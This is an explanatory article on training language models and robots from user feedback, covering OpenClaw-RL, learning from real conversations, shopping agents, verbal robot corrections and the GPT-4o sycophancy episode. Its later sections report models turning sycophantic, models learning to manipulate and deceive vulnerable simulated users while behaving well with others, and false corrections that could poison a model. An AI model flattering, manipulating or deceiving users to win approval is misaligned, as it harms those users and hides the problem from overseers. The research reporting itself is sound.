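Suppose the model begins its response with "The", as in "The total is 40". Without the hint, "The" had a probability of 60%, "Let" (as in "Let me open the file") had 20%, and the other two candidates had 10% each. With the hint, "The" falls to 20% and "Let" rises to 60%. The differences in log-probability are about −1.1 and 1.1, so the program trims them to −1 and 1. A is then −0.6 for "The" and +0.2 for "Let". The score of −1 only steered the model away from this response, while the hint also steers it toward "Let".

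Rosenstein and Barto's rule also added two such terms, but a supervisor had to supply the better action. In OpenClaw-RL, the model infers the better action from the hint.

### How many sessions the training took

Wang and colleagues tested the system with three users, each played by a language model. A student wanted homework answers without bold text, numbered lists or other signs of AI writing. A teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted warm comments with phrases such as "well done!". The first message of each session did not mention the preference. A method succeeded once the model's first response satisfied the user in three sessions in a row. The table shows the average number of sessions each user needed, over five trials.

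| Method | Users share one model | Each user has a separate model |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Evaluation alone | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Direction alone | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, a memory system | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, another memory system | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Adding direction to evaluation cut the number of sessions needed by more than a quarter in both conditions, but direction alone was by far the slowest method. Wang and colleagues explain that direction carries more information but is available less often. When a satisfied user writes "thanks, looks good", the judge can assign a score but has nothing to turn into a hint.

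The memory systems need no training. They store what they have learned about the user and add it to later requests. With separate models, they performed about the same as the combined method, and for the student Mem0 was clearly faster (13.4 sessions against 19.2). However, the stored notes take up space in every request.

The combined method had an advantage only when the users shared a model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the three preferences were related, so progress on one helped with the others. A simpler reason may also be that the shared model had received more updates by each user's tenth session, because three users produce 16 samples sooner than one does.

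The choice of hint also mattered. The judge wrote three hints per correction, and the program kept the one that changed the model's most likely tokens least. In a test with a larger model, this method took 12.5 sessions on average. Picking hints at random took 16.1, slightly more than the 15.8 for evaluation alone, so random selection removed the benefit of the hints.

The comparison is useful for choosing between training methods but provides little evidence about real users. The simulated users had fixed preferences about style, which a program could check by counting tokens or looking for certain phrases. Meeting such a preference doesn't necessarily improve the work. In one example, a comment that read "Correct answer: 189 hours" became several paragraphs of praise with emojis.

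### Learning from real conversations

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that shows the model the user's next message and checks, without a judge, which tokens of the model's earlier response become more or less likely. In one example, a user asks for YES or NO only and the model answers "YES, water is wet." When the user complains, everything after "YES" becomes less likely. The method uses whatever the message implies for each token, so it never separates evaluation from direction.

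They trained several models on 14,000 real conversations that other researchers had selected because they contained feedback. An 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The model also improved slightly at following instructions, mathematics and coding. A model half that size gained more on AlpacaEval (37.9% to 46.1%) but became slightly worse at mathematics and coding. With conversations chosen at random, the larger model still gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval but became slightly worse at mathematics and coding. Selecting conversations that contain feedback therefore makes the training more effective, but a model can still learn something from unselected ones.

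Sometimes the user's actions provide the evaluation and their words provide the direction. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used records from a shopping assistant on JD.com, a large Chinese online shop. The researchers first trained a model to rank the product the customer eventually bought near the top of its list. They then trained it on customers' replies. In this second stage, the same model acted as the teacher after being shown the reply.

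| Training | Purchased item in the top ten | Responses that fixed the customer's problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 54.7% |
| Purchases only | 85.7% | 56.8% |
| Replies only | 59.6% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then replies | 89.1% | 60.2% |

Each signal mainly improved what it described. Adding replies to purchases improved the ranking a little, but adding purchases to replies fixed only about one more problem out of 812. The second column is less certain than the first because another language model judged whether a response fixed the problem.

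The replies were also less direct than "you should have checked the file first". Only 8% openly criticised the assistant for ignoring a stated requirement. About 66% added a requirement that the assistant could have inferred, and 24% rejected the suggestion without saying what would be better. These rejections were purely evaluative, but the researchers trained on them as directive feedback.

Even the evaluation in a user's reply can be hard to interpret. The judge in OpenClaw-RL counts it as a success when the user moves on. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which trains a small language model on users' reactions, the scoring program first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict. It sets aside silence, sarcasm, moving on without comment, and thanks for the effort rather than the result. This misses some genuine approval but avoids rewarding the model when a user has given up.

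### Correcting a robot in words

Language models also let people correct robots in ordinary sentences. According to the survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), systems from 2023 and 2024 accepted verbal corrections during a task, and some used them as training data so that the robot wouldn't repeat the mistake. More recent work examines which mistakes verbal corrections can fix and whether the robot remembers them.

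In Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues' *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026), a person watches a robot fail and writes one sentence about it. A language model converts "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" into a direction (down), a size (50% to 80% of the largest possible step, for "more") and a time window. The system adds this movement to the robot's own actions, and the robot then finishes the task unaided. As in corrective COACH, the person supplies a direction and the designer decides the size of the step.

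After the researchers moved the base of a real robot arm, it picked and placed familiar objects in 10 of 30 attempts in each of two conditions. With one corrective sentence per group of ten attempts, it succeeded in all 30. With a new object, its successes rose from 2 to 24 when it received corrections. It failed every time at folding a shirt and stacking boxes, with or without a correction.

The researchers explain this by the type of failure. They sorted 133 failures of two robot models in simulation. In fewer than a quarter, the robot had chosen the right target but moved too far or not far enough. In most of the others, it had misunderstood the instruction or picked the wrong object, and pushing the arm further down doesn't make it switch to the right bowl. A correction can also make the robot fail when it would otherwise have succeeded. When the researchers replayed one correction on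 50 attempts at a microwave task, it fixed five of the nine failures but turned eight of the 41 successes into failures.

Kwon and colleagues point out that their robot learns nothing, since the program only replays the correction. The system in *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps corrections for later use. A language model writes the program that a robot arm runs. When the arm fails, a person may say "grasp the cup from the top". The language model then rewrites the program and saves the correction as a general rule, which it reads before writing the next program.

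Six people each taught the arm to stand a cup upright on a table and then a box upright on a shelf. With the rules from the first task, the arm asked for help 0.83 times per trial on the second, compared with 4.67 times without them. Three of the six people never had to correct it. Like the memory systems in the OpenClaw test, this method stores directions as text and leaves the model unchanged.

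Both teams also replaced the person with a model that watched the robot and wrote the corrections. In Chen and colleagues' eight tasks, average success fell from 81% to 38%. In Kwon and colleagues' simulations, the model's corrections fixed none of the failures. Their model was GPT-5 mini with a simple prompt, so a newer one might do better, but they cite a test in which GPT-6 Astra, controlling a robot directly, interpreted the tasks correctly but got heights, angles and timing wrong. The human corrections in Kwon and colleagues' study came from the researchers, who knew what the program could use.

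Neither robot learned from praise. A person who can say "lower" needs a "wrong" button less, but the robot then has no record of which of its movements the person liked.

### What training on approval does at scale

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

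OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a model update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse. The update also changed other things, including the use of memory, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

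The pre-release checks relied partly on the same kind of approval. Small user trials and most of the automated tests went well, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. TAMER also relies on short-term feedback, but it assumes that the teacher can foresee the consequences of the agent's actions. A user whom a model has just encouraged to quit their job can't yet know how that will turn out, so their thumbs-up shows only that the answer was pleasant to read.

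Training on approval can also produce worse behaviour than flattery. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly reveal the problem.

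Researchers disagree about how much preference training contributes to sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that the usual measure, how often a model changes its answer when a user objects, mixes up the model's initial confidence with the strength of the objection's effect. Suppose an objection always divides the odds of the model's answer by four. A model that gives its answer a 90% probability drops to 69% and keeps it, while one that starts at 70% drops to 37% and changes its answer. Only the second looks sycophantic, although the objection had the same effect on the odds in both cases. Across 13 models, the study found that training after the initial stage changed models' confidence in their answers far more than it changed the effect of users' claims.

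Changing an answer after a user objects isn't always a fault. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts the cases where the model changes a right answer to a wrong one separately from those where it corrects a wrong answer.

### A user can also direct an agent wrongly

Directions could reduce the ambiguity of approval. A thumbs-up may mean that an answer was correct, short or flattering, but it doesn't show which. A direction such as "Give me the figures without the compliments" specifies what the user wants. A developer can also read a written hint and reject it before training, whereas a single thumbs-up contains no explanation to check.

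Directions can be false, and a false one may do more harm than a mistaken rating. Suppose the agent correctly answers that 7 × 8 is 56, and the user replies, "No, it's 54, please fix it." The judge in OpenClaw-RL is instructed to treat any request for a change as negative feedback, so the correct answer scores −1. If the judge also turns the reply into a hint, the second term of the loss moves the model towards 54. The two signals then agree only because both come from the user's mistake.

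A robot may receive conflicting signals, but here the signals agree, so the program gets no warning. A judge that checked the arithmetic could withhold the hint, but it would also have to ignore the request for a change when scoring the answer. This would be much harder with claims that are difficult to check, such as medical advice.

Detailed explanations make correct directions more useful, but they may also make false ones more persuasive. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a 2025 study by Kim and Khashabi, who found that models yielded more readily when a user gave detailed reasoning, even if the conclusion was wrong. Casual objections also swayed the models more than formal criticism did.

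Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections or malicious instructions could poison a model that learns from them directly, and call for stronger filtering. Their experiment didn't test this, because the simulated users asked only for harmless changes of style. Kleine Buening and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. The method largely ignores irrelevant messages, but that doesn't protect it from false corrections, which are relevant.

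A developer can limit the damage by treating preferences and corrections differently. If a user asks for shorter answers, the user is the authority, and the agent can safely learn that preference for that person. If the user says that a calculation is wrong or a program has a bug, the agent can redo the calculation or run the program before it learns anything. The developer should be more cautious in both cases if users share a model, because one user's feedback then changes everyone else's answers.
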